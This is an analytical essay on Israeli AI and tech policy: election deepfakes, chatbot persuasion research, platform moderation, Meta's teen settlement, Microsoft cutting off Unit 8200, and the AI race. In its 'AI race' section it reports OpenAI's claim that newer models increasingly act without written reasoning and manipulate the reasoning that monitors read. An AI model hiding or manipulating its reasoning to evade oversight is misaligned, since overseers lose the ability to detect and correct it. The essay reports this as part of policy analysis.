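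Shwartz Altshuler had expected little from Sohlberg, whom she described as a conservative judge unlikely to press the Knesset for legislation. He left legislation to the Knesset, but he went further than she had predicted by making his own rules, which bound the parties, unlike the soft regulation she criticises elsewhere.

The rules did not require parties to disclose how they used AI to target voters and personalise messages, which labels do not reveal. Eitan Ginzburg, a Knesset member who sat on the committee, had wanted this disclosure. Labelling rules for Israeli parties also could not stop foreign governments or anonymous accounts. The State Comptroller found that in March 2026 Israel still had no comprehensive policy on foreign digital influence and no authority to coordinate its response.

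Some critics thought the committee was wasting time on trivial matters. An opinion column on Walla, an Israeli news site, complained in August that the committee had to spend hours on whether briefly showing a cannon in the background of a video was a forbidden use of army property.

The committee's guidance on chatbots was voluntary, and companies that ignored it faced no penalty. On 12 October the committee's acting director general told voters not to consult AI about their vote, ynet reported. A senior committee official also warned of political bias in chatbots and asked technology companies to avoid recommending how to vote, according to Walla.

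### Prediction markets and simulated voters

The Israel Democracy Institute has also asked for more openness about election forecasts that are not polls. Israeli law requires anyone who first publishes an election poll to disclose who commissioned and conducted it, along with details such as the sample size and margin of error. An overview listed on the institute's *Elections in the AI Era* page proposes extending transparency requirements to prediction markets such as Polymarket and to "synthetic simulations".

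On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. Suppose a contract pays one dollar if Likud finishes first. If it costs 60 cents, the price implies a 60% chance of that result, which is different from 60% support among voters. The price also depends on who is trading, and a few wealthy traders can move it in a small market. In 2022, according to the American polling analyst G. Elliott Morris, markets gave the Republicans a 73% chance of winning the US Senate, but the Democrats kept it. In the 2024 presidential race, markets did better than polling models.

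In a simulation, an AI model answers questions as if it were different voters. A headline about a thousand simulated voters may look like it reports a poll of a thousand people, even though no real people answered the questions. Morris accepts that these methods may help with prediction but does not consider them polling.

The institute's proposal is sensible, but the disclosure rules for polls would have to change. A market has no sample, so readers would need to know how much money people had traded and how concentrated the bets were. For a simulation, they would need to know which model produced the answers and what data from real people it used. Israel could apply such rules to its own newspapers and broadcasters much more easily than to a foreign market.

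### The campaign and election day

Parties used AI heavily. On election day, Kennedy (2026) reported in *Inside the world's first 'AI election'* that researchers at Israel's Open University had analysed more than 50,000 posts by politicians and parties and classed almost 15% as containing AI-generated deepfakes. For Likud, the share was just under a third. Kennedy's examples included Eisenkot holding a baby with Abbas's face, so such content did not always deceive anyone. The Open University's share amounts to roughly 7,500 posts, which would take seven months to reach at the October peak of 35 deepfakes a day that Globes counted, so the two probably counted different things.

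Both camps made such videos. *Haaretz* also reported that dozens of bots originally created to undermine the Iranian government had been repurposed to support Netanyahu, according to an Al Jazeera article carried in Dominican Republic Post's *Bots, deepfakes and surveillance* (2026). This resembles the flooding that Shwartz Altshuler and Dror feared, though on a small scale.

FakeReporter, an Israeli group that tracks disinformation, published a study of election day the following afternoon. The false posts it examined had more than three million views in total, ynet reported. A post by Netanyahu received over two million of them. In it, he shared a report from the television station Channel 14 about unusual crowding at polling stations in Arab towns. The accompanying picture of a crowded polling station in Sakhnin was made with AI.

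This was close to the faked postponement Shwartz Altshuler had feared, but that would have kept people at home, whereas Netanyahu was urging right-wing voters to go out and vote. The case also exposed a possible gap in the labelling rules, since the picture came from a broadcaster and a politician passed it on.

Other falsehoods needed little or no AI. Netanyahu also shared a Channel 14 report, illustrated with a crumpled ballot slip, claiming that someone had spoiled right-wing parties' slips. The committee replied that it had found no evidence of systematic spoiling. An anonymous Telegram channel with 123,000 followers claimed that Ra'am officials had brought a truck carrying eight million shekels in cash to hand out to voters. FakeReporter found a network of accounts with suspected links to Iran.

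Turnout was 77.9%, according to Israel National News' *Final election results released* (2026), up from about 71% in 2022. This makes large-scale voter suppression unlikely, though it does not rule out an effect in particular towns.

The dispute over the result was more serious. Netanyahu's coalition won 53 of the 120 seats, the opposition bloc 48 and the Arab parties 19. On 29 October, people in Netanyahu's camp circulated unproven allegations that the Arab parties had bought votes with Qatari money (The Straits Times, *Netanyahu bloc finishes in lead but short of majority*, 2026). The parties and Qatar denied this, and Eisenkot accused Netanyahu of trying to "delegitimise" the election.

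The Shin Bet was already investigating suspected irregularities on Sohlberg's instructions. On 17 November the committee announced that the agency had so far found no evidence of vote-buying on a scale that could affect the results. The investigation continued, focusing more on subversion and foreign influence, according to *Shin Bet Chief declares* (Baruch, 2026). Before the election, Shwartz Altshuler had said on a Times of Israel podcast that attempts to delegitimise the results had already begun. She was right about the aim, but politicians relied largely on ordinary rumours, which a law on AI would not have stopped.

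### Do chatbots and deepfakes change votes?

A quarter of Israelis told the country's Internet Association that they were considering or intending to use a chatbot to decide how to vote. ynet gave four chatbots the same political views and got different recommendations. The test suggests that a voter's choice of chatbot could affect their vote, but it does not show that anyone followed the advice.

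Some experimental evidence supports her concern about persuasion. Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, had people talk to a chatbot instructed to argue for a candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland moved opposition voters by about ten points. These are large effects for political persuasion, but the participants had agreed to take part in a study, and the chatbots were instructed to persuade them. An ordinary chatbot asked for advice has no such instructions, though its maker or a poisoned source could bias it.

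The evidence on tailored messages is less alarming. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain and found that personalising the arguments made little difference. Models persuaded people mostly by giving them many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A chatbot that gives everyone the same dubious claims may therefore be more dangerous than one that tailors its arguments to each voter.

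The research on deepfakes is closer to Dror's view. *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media and (Sometimes) Real Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) found that fake videos convinced many Americans of scandals that had never happened, but no more often than the same falsehoods in text or audio. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) found that politicians could win back support by falsely dismissing a written report of a scandal as misinformation, but not by dismissing a video. Both papers' experiments predate AI video of today's quality, so people may now be more likely to believe a fake or doubt a real recording.

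None of these experiments took place in Israel, and the Israeli figures measure posts, views and likes, not votes. In 2026 each Knesset seat represented about 47,000 valid votes, less than 1% of the total, so even a small effect on voters could have changed which party won a seat.

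## Platforms, cloud providers and AI developers

Justice Sohlberg could order Likud to take down a false image, but had little power over the foreign services that spread it. Shwartz Altshuler has written about several such companies, whose decisions affect Israelis even though Israeli law has little control over them. She thinks social networks do too little about the content they carry and promote. She worried about Microsoft, however, because it enforced its own rules against the Israeli army.

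### Antisemitism as a business

In 2025 Temple University in Philadelphia suspended a student after an antisemitic altercation at a sports bar. Days later the student appeared on the podcast of Stew Peters, a Holocaust denier, who rewarded him with $100,000 in JPROOF, a cryptocurrency Peters had launched that April. The student also raised money on the crowdfunding site GiveSendGo for legal fees, relocation and mental health support. In *Antisemitism is no longer just an ideology*, published in The Forward, Shwartz Altshuler used the case to argue that antisemitism had also become "an economic model".

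Several people and companies can profit from such an episode. The student received gifts and donations. Peters got a guest who would interest his audience and publicity for a token he marketed as a way to escape Jewish influence over banking. Social networks sell advertising, so they benefit when a provocative post keeps people watching. Their ranking systems show the post to more users, some of whom may donate or buy the token.

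She gives few figures to support this in her op-ed. She does not estimate what Peters or any platform earned. She puts the student's total at tens of thousands of dollars, less than the stated value of the tokens alone, though the tokens' actual value depends on what buyers will pay.

She also wrote that AI was supplying this economy with automated hate speech, fake videos that support conspiracy theories, and disinformation tailored to each reader. AI makes these cheaper to produce, but the Temple case did not depend on any of them. A later case fits her argument better. On 1 February 2026, a token called GOYIM appeared on Solana, a public cryptocurrency network. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, published an analysis of the infrastructure behind the token, from generative AI to crypto exchanges.

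Shwartz Altshuler preferred regulation to education because education does not change what people are paid for. Someone who knows the history of the Holocaust can still make money by denying it. She still supported education, and suggested that Holocaust teaching should also prepare students for online influence and biased algorithms. But she wanted governments to act against the payment systems and technologies that make hatred profitable, and called governments' silence on hate-linked cryptocurrencies "permissive".

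Intervening here is reasonable, since a rule about payments can avoid restricting the speech itself. However, Shwartz Altshuler did not say what the rule should be. Someone would have to decide which tokens are linked to hate, and American law protects most hateful speech from government punishment. Israel could do little by itself about an American podcaster who pays an American student. She instead asked Jewish leaders around the world to press for new rules in Brussels and Washington.

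### The aftermath of Bondi

After gunmen attacked a Hanukkah event at Bondi Beach in Sydney on 14 December 2025, false claims about the attack spread within hours. In *The Bondi Attack and the Cognitive Fog of Online Antisemitism*, published by the Israel Democracy Institute and in the Jerusalem Post, Shwartz Altshuler described how they spread. A misleading headline becomes a short video, then a meme that people forward in private groups. A chatbot may later repeat part of the claim without its context. By then many people have seen the claim in several places, so it looks like common knowledge, and few can tell where it started.

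Automated filters miss much of this material because companies train them mainly to find slurs. A post claiming that Jews run the media contains no slur, and a filter may classify it as praise. Some users also write "Zionist" when they mean "Jew".

Shwartz Altshuler gave three examples of errors by Grok, the AI assistant on the social network X. It misidentified the civilian who had disarmed one of the attackers, dismissed genuine footage as an unrelated viral video, and inserted anti-Israeli propaganda into answers to questions that had nothing to do with Israel. She saw these errors as a pattern, not as isolated "hallucinations" (information a chatbot makes up). Three errors by one chatbot are thin evidence of a pattern across AI systems, but such errors matter a good deal in the first hours after an attack, when people have few reliable reports to compare with a chatbot's answer.

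She also wrote that governments such as Iran's and Qatar's spread hostile stories across platforms after attacks like this one. She gave no evidence in the op-ed that either had done so after Bondi.

Her proposals were mostly about disclosure. Platforms would have to reveal how they amplify information, how they target users, and when content is machine-generated. She also wanted resources for exposing coordinated manipulation of algorithms, and rules that treat the design of platforms and AI systems as a matter of public interest. An earlier op-ed on the Israel Democracy Institute's list had blamed digital antisemitism "first and foremost" on platforms that did not enforce their own moderation policies, while the Bondi article puts more weight on amplification.

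### Enforcement and free speech

Several groups collected antisemitic posts after the Bondi Beach attack. CyberWell, an Israeli non-profit that advises Meta, TikTok and YouTube on antisemitism, identified 87 posts and 77 comments on five large platforms between 14 and 23 December, as reported in its *Bondi Beach Terror Attack*. Some praised the attack, and others called it a "false flag" operation staged by Jews or Israel. The 164 items drew more than 8.1 million views, according to CyberWell's *Online Reaction to Bondi Beach Attack Glorified Terrorists* (2026). Australia's Online Hate Prevention Institute collected 653 items and classed 515 as antisemitic, as Narunsky reported in *An 'all-out assault' on the Jewish community*.

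These collections prove that the material existed and that some of it reached many people. They cannot show how common it was, because the researchers searched for it deliberately. They also do not show how much of it the platforms removed or how much AI had produced.

GNET (2026) offers more direct evidence on enforcement from posts in Arabic. One account called an attacker a hero on the day of the shooting, then claimed two days later that he was Jewish. Both posts were still online on 1 February. A TikTok video suggesting that people in Tel Aviv had searched for an attacker's name before the shooting had about 116,000 views by 4 February.

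Critics of stricter moderation can point to wrongful removals. In *Meta's Broken Promises* (2023), Human Rights Watch accused Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, of silencing support for Palestinians during the war in Gaza. Complaints of too little and too much moderation may both be accurate, since a company can miss hateful posts in Arabic while deleting lawful ones. If the law simply punished platforms for leaving antisemitism online, they would have good reason to delete anything doubtful. A filter that treated every hostile use of "Zionist" as an attack on Jews would also remove ordinary political criticism of Israel.

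The Israeli government already influences what Meta removes. Keller (2022) explained in *When Platforms Do the State's Bidding, Who Is Accountable?* that officials in many countries ask platforms to delete posts, and the platforms cite their own terms of service when they comply. Israel's Supreme Court declined to hold the state accountable for such removals in a case brought by the rights group Adalah. The Intercept's *Israel Asked Facebook to Censor Iran War Content, Internal Documents Show* (2026) reported further requests during the war with Iran. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told The Intercept that Meta had long complied with many Israeli requests, and warned against letting governments suppress speech merely by invoking national security.

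Shwartz Altshuler replied that she was not proposing "unreasonable limits to freedom of speech". That is largely fair for disclosure. Her rules might reveal how many of the TikTok video's 116,000 views came from TikTok's own recommendations. Disclosure alone would not require anyone to delete the video, so people could still watch it. Her call to regulate design could go further, and its effect on speech would depend on details she did not give. She also left out the informal government requests, which a disclosure law could cover.

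### Children and the Meta settlement

In August 2026 Meta agreed to settle claims by nearly every American state that it had designed Facebook and Instagram in ways that harm children. It will pay up to $16.7 billion, according to Axios' *Meta agrees to $17 billion deal* (2026), though other accounts put the total as high as $18 billion. Axios compared the deal to the tobacco settlement of the 1990s. Meta denied wrongdoing, and the agreement still needed court approval when the French child-protection group e-Enfance described it.

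The settlement mostly regulates the product and leaves the content alone. Ynet's *Meta agrees to $16.7 billion settlement and sweeping restrictions on teen use* lists many of the changes, which a court would supervise for ten years:

- Users under 18 get two hours a day, with private messages and long videos not counted. The limit covers Facebook and Instagram together.
- Both services are blocked for them between midnight and 6 a.m. unless a parent or other responsible adult overrides the block.
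- They can choose a feed that does not depend on Meta's recommendation algorithms, and can turn off autoplay.
- Meta hides the number of likes from them and bars them from using beauty filters.

Meta must also restrict notifications during school hours and improve its checks on users' ages. The other limits depend on these checks, because a 14-year-old with an adult account would escape those limits. Meta already used AI to find such accounts, but PBS reported that it did not always work. PBS also reported an objection that teenagers who stop after two hours may still be distressed because the design has left them craving more.

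The Israel Democracy Institute's *Meta Agreed to Protect America's Children. Who Will Protect Israel's?* welcomed Meta's settlement but found faults in it. No judge ruled that an addictive design breaks the law, so other countries gain no precedent. About $5 billion of the payment depends on Meta's competitors making similar changes, which the institute saw as a sign that the terms protect Meta's business. Meta has called on TikTok and YouTube to join. The condition is partly reasonable, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok.

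The changes apply only to American users. Israel has no comprehensive law that requires platforms to assess risks to children, make the safer settings the default, or show that their protections work in Hebrew and Arabic. In a 2024 Justice Ministry report, 63% of Israelis aged 12 to 17 said they had come across difficult or harmful online content connected to the war.

The op-ed called on the new Knesset to take up the matter. It suggested that, in the meantime, Meta voluntarily extend the American protections to Israel, examine how its systems behave in wartime, and publish results for Hebrew and Arabic. Bank Leumi, one of Israel's largest banks, had recently sued Meta over fraudulent advertisements that impersonated it, and wanted the court to make Meta change its systems as well as pay. The op-ed thought lawsuits were unlikely to solve the problem for children, who have no legal department.

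Israel would need to make some changes to the American terms before adopting them. The op-ed begins with a child who opens Instagram after a missile siren to find out what is happening. If the siren sounds at 2 a.m., the American rules would block the app until an adult intervened. An Israeli version would probably need an exception for emergencies, but the child might then watch the graphic videos that worry the institute for the rest of the night.

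### Unit 8200 and the cloud

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's main signals intelligence unit. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that the unit kept recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. According to the summary of the findings in *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (Berger, 2025), the unit had turned to Microsoft because it lacked the capacity to store a whole population's calls, and by July servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data.

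Microsoft had reviewed the army's use of its products earlier that year and found no breach of its terms, but it reached a different conclusion this time. Brad Smith, the company's president, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025) that it had disabled certain storage and AI services on 25 September. He wrote that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own business records, not the army's files, and found support for parts of the Guardian's account. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

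The Israel Democracy Institute had warned of something like this while the review was still under way. Its op-ed *Flying Out of Microsoft's Cloud* argued that cloud companies had become the "de facto regulators of states". It cited Amazon, which dropped WikiLeaks in 2010 and, in 2021, both NSO and Parler, a social network popular with supporters of the attack on the US Capitol. According to the op-ed, Amazon relied each time on a broad reading of vague terms of use. These customers were private organisations, so the Israeli case went further.

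After the cut-off, Shwartz Altshuler described four widening circles of risk in *Microsoft's kill switch threatens Israel's national security*. The first was intelligence. The second was software that the army uses to coordinate troops, which a company might disable next. The third was Nimbus, the government's cloud project, which is meant to provide local data centres and Israeli control of the data. Google and Amazon built it, and she argued that their acceptable-use rules still apply, so they could switch off a service even if the servers were in Petah Tikva. The fourth was civilian services, including airport face recognition and the app that warns Israelis of incoming missiles.

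Only the first of these had happened, and the harm is in dispute. She wrote that Microsoft had "dimmed the lights in a Tel Aviv data room". Unnamed military officials, who had an obvious reason to play down the damage, told Israeli reporters that the unit had expected the decision, backed up its data and lost no operational capability. Ynet's *Microsoft's ban of IDF Unit 8200 raises fears of growing tech boycott* reported that moving to another provider could take months. Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure* said that losing the ability to store the calls could harm security, because the army uses them to detect planned attacks.

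The risk to missile alerts seems much more remote. Microsoft acted against one surveillance programme, and nothing in its decision suggests that a company would block a warning to civilians. The argument about Nimbus depends on the contract, and Shwartz Altshuler did not quote its terms.

Her remedy was "local control", through an Israeli cloud or at least firm contractual guarantees. The institute's earlier op-ed also proposed a right of appeal in cloud contracts. An appeal process would be cheaper than a national cloud and would give the army time to move its data. *Digital Sovereignty* (Lorber, 2026), a policy paper from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, also treats control of digital infrastructure as a strategic matter.

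Berger, a legal scholar at Stanford, saw more value in a company's power to refuse. Courts tend to defer to governments on security, and intelligence agencies rarely restrain themselves. Unit 8200 had failed to prevent the Hamas attack of October 2023 and now had strong reasons to collect as much as it could. If nobody inside the state will check the unit, its supplier may be the only one who can. A coalition of rights groups wanted Microsoft to go further and, in Human Rights Watch's *Israel/Palestine* (2025), urged it to suspend any business that contributes to grave abuses by the Israeli army and other government bodies.

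Berger also saw dangers in companies refusing service. A company that objects to storing intercepted calls might have to consider whether it also objects to an intelligence officer listing targets in Excel. If companies cut off customers too readily, security agencies will avoid them and build systems that no outsider can stop. Berger recommended that companies publish clear policies on what they will not support, and raised the possibility that the American government could oversee such decisions.

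Shwartz Altshuler left the ethics of the surveillance for "a different article", which weakens her case because the surveillance was Microsoft's reason for acting. In 2020 she had objected that no court or independent body supervised the Shin Bet's tracking of Israelis. The Palestinians whose calls the army stored had even less protection, and full local control would remove the one outside check that worked. The institute's op-ed dealt with this better by asking Israel "above all" to make human rights part of its security and technology policies. If Israeli law limited such programmes and a court enforced the limits, foreign companies would have less reason to intervene.

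### The AI race

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind*, an essay about the systems his company was building (Pachocki, 2026). He expected AI to play a growing part in developing its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He also wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment (getting a system to pursue what people want) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

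OpenAI monitors its models mainly by reading the reasoning they write out before they answer. The company avoids rewarding or punishing this text in training, so the models have no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reported that the method was becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, and they are getting better at manipulating what they do write.

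Shwartz Altshuler responded on 17 September with a Hebrew article in the Israeli technology outlet People and Computers, *The Sorcerer's Apprentice and the AI Race*. The title recalls Goethe's poem about an apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water and then cannot stop it. She begins by saying that it is unusual for such a warning to come from the top of the industry. She highlights Pachocki's prediction that AI will surpass people in important fields, including AI development.

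Pachocki hoped companies would slow down voluntarily until they had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make such standards mandatory. Outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce them. This is close to the assessments Shwartz Altshuler and Cahane proposed in their 2023 book. But an Israeli regulator could at most set conditions for using OpenAI's models in Israel and could not stop a training run in the United States, so Shwartz Altshuler's case for binding law on this subject depends on other governments.

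The industry disagreed about how to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a deliberate slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed, according to the Israeli science site Hayadan. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that each company could slow down when necessary without waiting for an industry agreement. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to one that does not, which is the same weakness that Shwartz Altshuler and her colleagues found in Israel's voluntary AI principles.

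Fortune (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, its staff still set research priorities and decided whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its AI agents completed successfully had needed at least one human intervention. Pachocki's warning was about the next few years, and he based it partly on internal results that outsiders cannot check.

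### Digital twins and smart glasses

In late November 2026, Shwartz Altshuler discussed AI at work on a Globes podcast. Globes' *AI Is Creating a Digital Twin of Us. Will It Keep Working After We Leave?* (2026) lists three topics: how AI copies the way people think, who will protect workers once machines manage them, and how smart glasses could turn employees into spies at work.

A company might train a model on an employee's emails and reports until it can answer customers much as she would, then keep using it after she resigns. The documents may well belong to the employer, but the model also reproduces her judgement and manner. The privacy regulator's draft guidelines on AI might give her some protection, but she would have no general right to have her data deleted unless the Knesset adopts draft Amendment 15.

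Workers managed by automated systems have similar gaps in their protection. The Supreme Court's ruling against handing decisions to such systems concerned public officials, so it does not directly cover a private warehouse where software sets shifts and flags slow workers for dismissal.

Smart glasses may expose the people around the wearer more than the wearer. An employee who agrees to wear a camera also records documents left on desks, as well as colleagues and customers who have not agreed to be recorded. Shwartz Altshuler and Aridor Hershkovitz made the same objection to relying on consent when they presented their 2019 privacy bill.
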